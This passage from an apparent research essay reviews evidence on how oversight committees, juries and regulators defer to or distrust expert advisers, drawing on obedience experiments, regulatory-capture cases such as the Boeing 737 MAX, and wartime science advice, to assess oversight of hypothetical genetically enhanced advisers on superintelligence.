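Jurors in a technical case are closer to the position of a lay committee, because they must choose between experts whose evidence they may not be able to assess. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had given a worker cancer. The worker's expert testified either in fairly plain English, saying for example that PCBs caused liver disease, or in technical language, saying that they caused hepatomegaly. Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the two versions contained the same information. The expert also had either prestigious degrees and 45 published articles, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer publications. The other side's expert was eminent and used technical language in every version.

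Cooper and colleagues then asked each juror how likely it was that PCBs had caused the illness.

| The expert's testimony | Average estimate, eminent expert | Average estimate, less eminent expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 96% | 49% |
| Plain | 53% | 70% |

Credentials made a large difference when the testimony was technical. When the testimony was plain, the difference was smaller, in the opposite direction, and not statistically significant.

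The verdicts followed the same pattern but are weaker evidence. When the testimony was technical, 91 per cent of jurors found for the worker if his expert was eminent and 64 per cent if the expert was not. The article reports this difference as highly significant, but it compares only 12 jurors with 16. Recalculating from those numbers shows that a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The jurors also heard no cross-examination and did not deliberate, and either might have changed their minds.

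Cooper and colleagues interpret the result using a standard theory of persuasion, in which people either examine an argument or rely on a shortcut such as the speaker's expertise. People may take the shortcut because they do not care about the question. In a 1981 study that Cooper and colleagues describe, listeners judged a proposal for compulsory exams mainly by who had made it if the exams would not affect them, and by the quality of the arguments if they would. But people also take the shortcut when they care but cannot follow the argument. A committee deciding whether to build a superintelligent machine would presumably care a great deal, but that would not help its members understand a proof.

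One result does not fit this explanation well. Jurors correctly answered about seven out of ten factual questions about the testimony, and those who had heard the technical version did no worse. They seem to have remembered what the expert said, but perhaps they could not tell how much it proved, which is the problem Goldman predicted for novices.

An adviser's reputation matters most when listeners cannot check the advice, because they cannot tell from its content whether their trust is misplaced. If a highly regarded adviser proposes a bridge that would fall down, an engineer on the staff may find the error, even if he expects none at first. If she says that a certain line of AI research is too dangerous to pursue, the committee may have little to judge by except her reputation. The jurors also found the eminent expert far more convincing in technical language than in plain English. An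 adviser with a high reputation and a weak case might therefore be more persuasive if she made her case hard to understand.

The famous "Dr Fox" lecture provides little evidence of how far prestige alone can lead people to follow bad advice. In a 1973 study, Donald Naftulin and others had an actor with invented credentials give a lecture full of contradictions and meaningless phrases to psychiatrists and other educators, who rated it favourably. But the actor was also charming, his subject, mathematical game theory, was outside his listeners' field, and nobody heard the same lecture from a speaker without the credentials. People may also like a lecture without acting on it.

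Listeners who cannot follow an argument may also use a shortcut that counts against the speaker. *The "Hired Gun" Effect* describes three experiments in which mock jurors disliked and disbelieved experts who testified often and for high fees. The effect was most likely when the testimony was complex, so a body that could not assess an enhanced adviser's case might reject it because of who was paying her. Hearing from an opposing expert might not correct either shortcut, since opposing testimony only sometimes helps jurors see the flaws, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

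### Orders from doctors and experimenters

Experiments on obedience involve higher stakes than a review or a mock verdict, but they test how people respond to instructions, such as a doctor's to a nurse, while an enhanced adviser can only make recommendations.

In the best-known hospital study, which Charles Hofling and others published in 1966, a stranger calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. He told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug whose label gave a daily maximum of 10. The nurses did not know the drug, which was fictitious and harmless, and hospital rules forbade them to take such orders by telephone. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 set out to give it before an observer stopped them.

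The nurses had more reason to fear annoying a doctor than a committee would have to fear an adviser, but fear does not fully explain their compliance. In interviews afterwards, about half of those who had complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the rest had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Committee members could make either mistake with a trusted adviser who had no power over them. Failing to notice an error would be especially hard to correct, because members who have stopped checking do not know what they have missed.

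Rank and Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. Their caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses could talk to their colleagues before acting. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose. Because Rank and Jacobson changed several conditions at once and studied few nurses, we can't tell which change mattered most. Knowing the drug seems the most likely, because a nurse who knows what Valium does can judge the order for herself. Knowing the doctor might, if anything, have made the nurses more likely to obey.

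A decision body could easily copy the consultation by giving its members time to confer before they vote, but it would be harder to give them the equivalent of knowing the drug. Its members or staff would be like Rank and Jacobson's nurses, who knew the drug, when considering a plan that involved familiar engineering, but more like Hofling's, who did not, when the plan was based on ideas that only enhanced people understood.

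Talking to colleagues does not fully protect people from deferring to authority either, even when they are trained and working within their own field. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and others, in which 48 medical teams practised resuscitating a child and an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug treatment. Half the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when members challenged each other poorly and when the senior doctor behaved more hierarchically.

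People may also overestimate how well they would resist. Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would have refused. Most were students, and they answered with nothing at stake, so they are only loosely comparable to the nurses who received the call. Still, committee members' confidence that they could resist a brilliant adviser would be weak evidence that they could.

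Stanley Milgram's experiments suggest that people obey an authority less when another authority or their peers openly oppose it. Milgram told volunteers to give what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes. In the standard version, 65 per cent continued to the maximum, 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions, involving 740 volunteers, and found that 44 per cent reached the maximum. The experimenter's legitimacy and consistency were among the factors that affected obedience. Scientific American reports that in one version two authorities argued and gave conflicting instructions, and nobody continued to 450 volts. In another, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and fewer than 20 per cent of the real volunteers obeyed to the end.

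The basic effect still appears in recent research. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people in the usual role pressed all ten available switches, the last marked 150 volts.

Disagreement between authorities helps a decision body less than Milgram's result might suggest. His volunteers knew that hurting someone was bad, and many presumably wanted to stop, so the disagreement between the experimenters freed them to do what they already thought right. When two enhanced advisers disagree about whether a design is safe, the members are free to use their own judgement, but they may not be able to judge the design well. They would at least learn from the disagreement that one of the advisers is wrong, which they could not have learned from either adviser's prestige.

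### The opposite tendency

Researchers usually find that people give advice too little weight in ordinary decisions. They would give it too much if they deferred to experts as readily as Hofling's nurses did. People who have formed an estimate and then hear someone else's stay too close to their own, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* describes this discounting as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice, and notes that averaging the two estimates is usually the most successful strategy.

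*Context of advice*, a chapter of a thesis on the subject, points out that even averaging gives too little weight to an adviser who is much more accurate. Suppose a committee's estimates typically miss by 30 units and an enhanced adviser's by 10, and that their errors are independent. If the committee averages the two estimates, its typical error falls to about 16. If it gives the adviser's estimate a weight of only 30 per cent, the error is about 21. If it adopts her estimate outright, the error is 10. A committee with an honest and very accurate adviser could therefore lose a lot of accuracy by giving her advice too little weight.

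Another chapter of the thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that discounting may still be a sensible habit. People in the laboratory would earn more if they took more advice, but outside it, trusting too much can do serious harm. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans are hard to fool because they evolved to be vigilant about what others tell them. A discussion in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* similarly explains discounting by noting that other people may want to mislead us, so it makes evolutionary sense to favour our own beliefs to some extent. Argument then makes up for some of what this caution loses, because a listener who will not take someone's word may still accept a good reason.

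That account is reassuring when the two people have similar ability, but it depends on the listener being able to tell good reasons from bad ones. The chatbots' listeners hardly noticed which claims were false, even though nobody had asked them to trust the speaker. Vigilance also works best when people have their own opinion to compare with the advice. One explanation of egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons for their own estimates better than the adviser's. A committee considering a question about superintelligence might have few reasons of its own, and so discount the advice less than people do in these experiments.

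Discounting also doesn't by itself separate good advice from bad. A committee that moves only a third of the way towards every recommendation does the same with unsound ones. In a yes-or-no decision, it could as easily reject a sound plan as a disastrous one because the adviser didn't overcome the members' first impression.

### Whether enhanced people would have prestige at all

The eminent people in these experiments had all gained their standing in ways that society already respects. It is less clear how people would regard someone whose intelligence came from a technical procedure. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people accept advice more or less readily from someone they believe to be enhanced.

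According to Mayor, Daehne and Bianchi (2020), in *The Dark Triad of personality and attitudes toward cognitive enhancement*, the few studies of public attitudes had suggested that people found cognitive enhancement largely unacceptable. *Human enhancement and personality* found more negative assumptions about genetic and drug enhancement than about stimulating the brain with electric currents or uploading the mind to a computer. Germline engineering, the method Benson-Tilsen favours, is one of the genetic methods. But people could disapprove of enhancement without distrusting those who have been enhanced, and someone enhanced before birth would not have chosen it.

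The nearest evidence about people concerns bionics. In the first study in *Disabled or Cyborg?*, participants rated "cyborgs" as much colder than able-bodied people, and as cold as they rated homeless people. To the researchers' surprise, they did not rate cyborgs as more competent. A later article, *Embodied Digital Technologies*, summarises this line of research as showing that people see cyborgs as both colder and more competent. It defines cyborgs as people who use bionic devices to gain abilities beyond the normal range, and says that those who use them to make up for a disability are still seen as warm. An enhanced adviser would belong with the first group, if the comparison holds at all. It may not, because people picture a cyborg as partly a machine, while a woman with an unusual genome would look like anyone else.

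*Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists* explains that psychologists count honesty and sincerity as part of warmth, and find that perceived warmth affects attitudes to a person or group more than perceived competence does. A committee might accept that an enhanced adviser was brilliant but, if she seemed cold, still doubt that she was on its side. That doubt would not be foolish, because technical checks of her advice cannot reveal her aims. But if it came from a stereotype, it would apply equally to honest and dishonest advisers.

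Suspicion would also do harm, but in a different way from prestige, because it would lead the committee to reject more sound advice. If distrust divided the odds of acceptance by 3.2 instead of multiplying them, the committee that accepts 70 per cent of sound recommendations and 20 per cent of unsound ones would accept only 42 per cent and 7 per cent respectively. Its discrimination, the gap between those two rates, would fall to 35 percentage points, which is lower than under the influence of the adviser's prestige.

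Both reactions might occur in turn. The first enhanced advisers would face the stigma with no achievements to offset it, so a committee might ignore them even when they were right. If some of them then cured diseases or proved famous conjectures, people would have reason to admire them, and might extend that admiration to newcomers who had done nothing to earn it. How much a committee trusted an adviser could then depend more on when she arrived than on how good her advice was.

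## How oversight bodies come to side with those they oversee

The reviewers, jurors and nurses in those experiments dealt with an authority for a few hours at most. A decision body would work with the same advisers for years, rely on them for explanations and perhaps come to like them. Government regulators have this kind of relationship with the companies they oversee. Some have ended up siding with the companies instead of the public, a familiar danger known as regulatory capture.

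A captured oversight body still holds meetings, asks questions and votes. Over the years, it could become worse at telling the advisers' sound arguments from unsound ones, even if its members could have judged each argument well in their first month.

### Three routes to capture

The oldest theory of capture explains it by material interest. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors is worth $10 million a year to each of five companies and costs each of 50 million customers $1 a year. The companies will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly any customers will spend time opposing it to save a dollar. Officials may also go easy on companies that might later hire them. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) reports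 that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010.

Enhanced advisers with large budgets could capture a committee this way, but so could anyone else with money. Payments and job offers also leave records that an investigator can find. The other two routes leave fewer traces and don't require anyone to act in bad faith.

Oversight bodies can come to side with those they oversee in several ways, one of which is "information capture". Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term to mean gaining control over a decision by supplying far more information than the message requires. American agencies must consider everything people submit about a proposed rule, and they risk losing in court if they overlook a serious objection. Appeal courts limit the length of briefs, but nobody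 limits the length of submissions to an agency, so companies have good reason to send too much.

Groups that represent the public cannot afford to read all the material companies submit to regulators, and they struggle to interest donors in the details of a pollution-monitoring schedule. As these groups drop out, most of the objections officials have to answer come from the industry. Officials may act conscientiously each time they concede one of the best-supported objections, but the rule still shifts in the industry's favour. Wagner argues that this can happen even if officials are determined to resist and companies are not trying to manipulate them.

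Regulators also depend on companies to explain what they are regulating. One official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), quoted by Wagner, said that without the industry's help the agency would consult textbooks and write ridiculous rules. A company official described leading a nine-month effort to draft a regulation, which ran to 300 pages with its technical data. The company submitted it before the agency had really begun its own work, and the company official thought it had a tremendous impact. A company that writes the first draft has a large say in which questions the agency considers.

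Wagner cites a preliminary study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before publishing a proposed rule, the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Between the proposal and the final rule, it made an average of more than ten changes that weakened the rule and two that strengthened it. These figures suggest that officials heard very little from anyone who might have disagreed with industry. They do not prove that the final rules were bad, because companies may have had more technical mistakes to point out.

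Kwak calls the remaining route cultural capture, and divides it into identity, status and relationships. An official who must choose between two arguments she cannot fully assess will rely partly on how much she trusts the people making them. She is likely to trust people more if they seem like her, if she looks up to them, or if she sees them socially. She may not notice this influence, because the argument she accepts also has reasonable points in its favour.

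Small groups can produce such loyalties quickly. In a study Kwak describes, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. He also illustrates the influence of status with an example from banking. Regulators who might not have understood the mathematics had to decide how much capital banks should hold. The old rule treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The alternative was a set of statistical models that had been little tested in practice but had the support of famous economists. A committee would face much the same choice if an enhanced adviser told it that its safety rules were crude and that she had a better theory, because even if she was right about the rules, her theory could be wrong.

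Relationships can affect people who want nothing from each other. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman felt flattered and more sympathetic to US Treasury officials after meeting them, and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak notes that the only material benefit was cookies. This kind of influence favours those with the resources to meet regulators often. In early 2011 the chair of an American financial regulator said that 90 per cent or more of its 475 meetings over the previous five months had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

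Kwak thinks cultural capture may be harder to reverse than bribery. A bribed official will switch sides for a larger bribe, but one who has adopted an idea partly because of the people who hold it may not realise why she believes it. That makes it hard to change her mind with either money or argument.

### The Federal Reserve Bank of New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, failed to foresee the financial crisis of 2008. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, Beim interviewed dozens of employees and reported that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses and that managers made decisions by consensus, which watered down the findings. Some people thought supervisors had been too deferential to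 the banks. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

Lack of information does not fully explain the failure. Beim found that officials had noticed the growing risks before the crisis and given long presentations about them, but that none of the meetings ended with a decision to act.

Beim recommended hiring examiners who were willing to speak up. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, and stationed her inside Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her seven months later. By then she had recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica used for its report.

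One set of recordings concerns Goldman's deal with Banco Santander, a Spanish bank. For a fee of about $40 million, Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, reducing the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, thought the deal was "legal but shady" and wanted his staff to investigate. Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a statement from the Fed that it had no objection. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, the officials moved on. One examiner worried afterwards that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, although the law required Goldman to answer the Fed's questions. People who are used to relying on someone's cooperation may hesitate to risk it, even when they have the power to insist.

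The Santander deal is weak evidence of capture, though, because the Fed may have held back for good legal reasons rather than to please the bank. Silva disliked the deal, and he told Segarra that the Fed's general counsel had restrained him because the counsel did not want the Fed to claim powers it lacked.

The dispute that preceded Segarra's dismissal is more troubling. She spent nearly seven months examining whether Goldman had a company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and concluded that it had none that met the Fed's guidance. According to Segarra and another examiner, specialists who covered other banks agreed. Then a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct included a section on conflicts. Silva urged Segarra to change her conclusion, and asked why they could not say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it dramatically. Segarra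 said she would accept being overruled after she submitted her findings, but would not change them herself. Silva fired her a week later.

The New York Fed said it dismissed her only for poor performance. Some colleagues had found her abrasive, and a judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on the merits. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that Goldman's code of conduct did not meet the Fed's guidance. The recordings come from one party to the dispute, and journalists chose the extracts. Even so, they show a manager pressing an examiner to withdraw a finding before she had submitted it. If she had agreed, later readers of the assessment could not have known from it that the specialist had reached a different conclusion.

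### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual company engineers, who dealt directly with FAA staff. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these people itself, in its own unit. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, 2021) reports that about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this unit, overseen by an FAA office of just over 40 people. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself.

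The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The fullest official account is *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives. Its investigators found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. The staff decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail from 0.6 to 2.5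 degrees. In an earlier timeline, the Inspector General reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but that key certification engineers said they did not.

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA had known about MCAS. But different groups had received the information in fragments, so it was hard for any of them to recognise what it meant for safety.

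Boeing's authorised employees were supposed to fill such gaps. They owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing controlled their careers. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. House investigators found that some of the authorised employees knew about the test, but that nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

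The FAA sometimes had the relevant information. The House investigators also described two disputes in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, one over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris and the other over protecting the 787 from lightning. Not everyone blamed delegation for the crashes. A committee of experts appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in 2020 that the certification system was effective and recommended keeping delegation.

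### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that industry deliberately and repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, one must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. One must then show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and took steps that could plausibly have caused much of it.

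People often allege capture on much weaker evidence. Wallach, reviewing the book, repeats the editors' complaint that most people who make such claims don't rigorously try to establish cause. According to *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter in the same book, several generations of research have mostly found partial correlations between what agencies decided and what industries wanted. An agency that always followed the evidence would also produce such a correlation whenever the industry happened to be right. Distinguishing a captured agency from one that follows the evidence requires knowing what the agency would have done without the industry's influence.

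Capture is also a matter of degree. Kwak explains that strongly captured regulation harms the public, while weakly captured regulation still does some good, though less than it should. In ProMarket, Carpenter argues that capture alone rarely justifies abolishing a regulatory system, even though agencies should always guard against it.

By this standard, the case against the New York Fed is incomplete. Kwak thinks it is hard to show that American financial regulators in general acted against the public interest as people could have understood it at the time. A bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad, and there were plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper. Segarra's finding is easier to assess, because the Fed's guidance specified what a policy should contain. But ProPublica reports no evidence that Goldman asked the Fed to change the finding, and Silva said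 the Fed's lawyers had concluded that Goldman did have a policy. The recordings are good evidence that officials were reluctant to confront Goldman, but not that Goldman caused their reluctance.

The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* criticises Beim for treating capture as a management problem. The think tank, which wants to end the Fed's role as a regulator, believes giving regulators more power makes capture worse. But Segarra's experience does not show whether the resistance she met came from poor management or from something no manager could have fixed.

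The case against the FAA is stronger. Its duty to protect passengers is clear, and the minutes of the 2013 meeting show that Boeing wanted to avoid extra scrutiny. But engineers who had not learned how powerful MCAS had become were uninformed, which is different from sharing Boeing's outlook. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Carpenter and Moss's definition does not require officials to have bad motives, so a repeatedly deceived agency could still count as captured. The disputes over rudder cables and lightning are the best evidence of a pattern. FAA engineers might have missed the flaw even if they had done all the work themselves.

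A decision body that depended on enhanced advisers would find it much harder to show that the advisers had captured it. Investigators of the 737 MAX could compare the FAA's decisions with safety standards they understood. But the decision body's members might have no independent view of what a sound plan would be, so they could not tell whether the advisers had led them away from one.

### What would differ with enhanced advisers

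Kwak lists several conditions that make cultural capture more likely: the overseers resemble the people they oversee and know them socially, the industry has a purpose the overseers can identify with, its people have high status, and the issues are technically complex. Enhanced advisers working to prevent human extinction would have an admirable purpose and an extremely complex subject, and successful ones would probably have high status. It is less certain that the overseers would see them as similar to themselves. The members of the decision body would be unenhanced and might regard the advisers as outsiders, which would offer some protection against capture but also lead them to reject some sound advice. However, people who chose to serve on such a body would probably share the advisers' aims, and years of working together could make up for the difference.

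The supply of independent reviewers would depend heavily on how far enhancement went. If intelligence follows a bell curve, about 11 million people alive today are at least three standard deviations above the mean, about 260,000 are at least four above, about 2,300 are at least five above, and probably nobody is seven above. A decision body could therefore find unenhanced people as intelligent as a modestly enhanced adviser, although few of them would know the subject. Reviewers as able as the most strongly enhanced advisers would have to come from the same small group as those advisers.

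Such reviewers would resemble Boeing's authorised employees in that they would come from the group whose work they were checking and might have friends and rivals in it. Unlike Boeing's employees, they could work for someone else, so they need not face the same pressure from an employer. But they might share the advisers' blind spots, as Benson-Tilsen fears, and the advisers' interest in keeping the public's trust. The FAA could in principle have hired thousands more engineers to do the checking itself, but a decision body could not hire unenhanced reviewers able to check the advisers' work if there were none.

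Less able reviewers could still catch some errors, such as a wrong figure or an unsupported assumption, in a plan they could not have written themselves. But even competent reviewers would not be enough, as the New York Fed's experience suggests. Segarra and the other specialists knew their subject, but their managers could decide what to do with their conclusions. A decision body that admired its advisers might likewise discount a reviewer's objections.

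The advisers would also have to explain the question itself. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an existing system affected how much attention the software received, because people expect to look harder at something new. An enhanced adviser might tell a committee that her design for an AI system was a small variation on one it had already approved. If she were mistaken, the committee would examine the design too lightly, even though she had been honest. EPA officials who doubt one company's account of a chemical process can ask its competitors or hire an engineer who has worked in the industry. But if only enhanced people understood the ideas behind the design, the committee could get a second explanation only from another enhanced person.

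As a committee came to trust an adviser who had given good advice for years, it would gradually check less of that advice. Suppose that five of every 100 recommendations are unsound, and that reviewing all 100 catches three of the five, so the committee accepts two unsound plans. If it reviews only one recommendation in ten, chosen at random, it catches 0.3 unsound plans per 100 on average and accepts 4.7, more than twice as many, even though the adviser is no less reliable than before.

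For most advice that might be a reasonable trade-off, since the committee would avoid nine-tenths of the work of reviewing. It would be a bad one if the adviser had aims of her own and held back her one self-serving recommendation until checks were rare, or if the committee relaxed its checks on plans for superintelligence because of her record in fields where mistakes soon become obvious.

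## Three histories of eminent scientists advising governments

A scientist who advises a leader directly can affect policy in an afternoon, whereas capture changes the outlook of a whole office over years. The leader may be no better able to judge the scientist's claims than a decision-making body would be to judge an enhanced adviser's. Twice in the last century, over the bombing of Germany in 1942 and the X-ray laser in the 1980s, a government backed a scientist whose claims other experts thought badly exaggerated. In 1949, the American government overruled some of the most admired physicists of the time on the hydrogen bomb.

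### Cherwell and the bombing of German cities

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, was Winston Churchill's friend and chief scientific adviser, and ran the prime minister's Statistical Section. Churchill needed the help. According to The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*, he had twice failed the entrance examination for the army college at Sandhurst because of his poor mathematics.

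On 30 March 1942 Cherwell sent Churchill a short calculation. A ton of bombs dropped on a British town had made 100 to 200 people homeless. Each new bomber would fly about 14 missions with about 3 tons of bombs, dropping some 40 tons before it was lost. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs, or 200,000 tons, fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, they would make at least 20 million of the roughly 22 million people there homeless. Cherwell had little doubt that this would break the Germans' spirit, because people in Hull had shown signs of strain after losing only a tenth of their houses.

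Anyone could follow the arithmetic, but few people could check the numbers behind it. Henry Tizard, a government scientist who had led the pre-war work on air defence, wrote to Cherwell on 15 April to question them. He expected only 7,000 bombers, thought that new navigational aids would not be ready before 1943, and doubted that more than a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets. Tizard's figures for bombers and accuracy reduce Cherwell's 200,000 tons to 70,000. Overall, he thought the estimate was five times too high. Patrick Blackett, who directed operational research for the navy, independently concluded that it was six times too high. Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* quotes the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who recalled everyone agreeing that if Tizard and Blackett were right, the offensive was not worth concentrating on.

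Cherwell replied that he had done the calculation for the prime minister's benefit, not as statistical analysis, and that the effects would be catastrophic even if the figures were somewhat off. The point was reasonable, since at his own rate 70,000 tons would still make at least 7 million people homeless. But his case then depended on the claim about morale, for which he had less evidence. On 8 April, nine days after his minute, the scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman published their survey of the raids on Hull and Birmingham. They had found anxiety, but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town.

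The critics got a hearing when the Cabinet asked John Singleton, a High Court judge, to look into the competing views. His position was much like that of a lay member of a decision body. In May he reported that he doubted whether Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of continuous and increasing bombing if Russia held out on land. Germany fought on for almost three years, though the heaviest bombing came late in that period.

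Snow made the quarrel famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960, which he published as *Science and Government*. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), he said that the post-war bombing survey had found Cherwell's estimates ten times too high. He also quoted Tizard's verdict that Britain had used more manpower and resources on the offensive than Germany lost in manpower through the damage. Snow blamed what he called court politics, in which a person gains influence through one powerful patron, and he warned against ever again giving a single scientist such a position. Wilkie likewise stresses that nobody else able to check the calculations had comparable political influence. Tizard's opponents called him a defeatist, and by Wilkie's account the government gave him no more work until the end of the war.

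An earlier dispute between the two men supports Snow's explanation. In the mid-1930s Lindemann joined the committee on air defence that Tizard chaired and attacked its decision to put radar first, preferring other schemes, including one for bombing enemy aircraft from above. The Spectator (1961), reviewing Snow's book, describes him as outnumbered and overruled. Two members resigned over his behaviour, and the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without him. Lindemann was presumably just as clever and forceful then as in 1942, but by 1942 his friend was prime minister. The comparison is imperfect, because in 1942 he also had the air force's support.

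Many historians reply that Snow gave the minute too much importance, because the government had largely settled the policy before Cherwell wrote it. In September 1941 the air force's own planners had calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. The directive for Bomber Command to attack whole urban areas is dated 14 February 1942, six weeks before the minute. On this view, Cherwell's calculation was convenient support for what the air force and the government already meant to do. The air minister and the head of the air force were delighted with it, although they doubted that they could achieve the results he predicted. The minute may still have mattered, because the army and navy were competing with Bomber Command for resources that spring, and the calculation helped Bomber Command keep its share.

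Cherwell also gave the air force unwelcome news. In 1941 he had started an inquiry into photographs taken during raids, which found that fewer than a third of the aircraft that bombed had come within five miles of their target. Langworth writes in *Frederick Lindemann* that Cherwell himself had brought Tizard, Zuckerman and Bernal to Churchill's attention. Snow openly preferred Tizard, as the blog Chicago Boyz notes.

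### Teller and the X-ray laser

Edward Teller, the physicist whom newspapers called the father of the hydrogen bomb, helped found Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s he promoted a Livermore project called Excalibur. In its design, a nuclear bomb exploding in space would power dozens of X-ray lasers, each aimed at a different Soviet missile, in the instant before the explosion destroyed the lasers. Teller had known Ronald Reagan for years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018) traces Reagan's interest in missile defence to his visit to Teller at Livermore in 1967, when Reagan was governor of California. In March 1983, as president, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that became known as "Star Wars".

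Teller then wrote to officials about the laser's progress. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later compared his letters with what the laboratory's managers had been telling the same officials. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, on 22 December 1983 that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering.

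Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, drafted a correction to tell Keyworth that the agreement was only qualitative, that many physics questions were still open, and that engineering could not yet begin. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist, had been briefed on the project, and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

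A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Nobody had yet tried the concept in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another letter, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel held that one back too. He objected that Woodruff was asking Nitze for money outside the usual budget process, and suggested he make his point in person.

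Woodruff therefore got to put his side, but only to some of the people who had heard Teller's. He met Keyworth briefly in February 1984, and a year later he spent about two hours with Nitze and went through Teller's letter in detail. He left Nitze nothing in writing, so anyone who later opened Nitze's files would have found Teller's claims but no correction. He never reached McFarlane or William Casey, the director of the CIA. Teller's protégé Lowell Wood briefed Casey in April 1985, relying partly on test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong.

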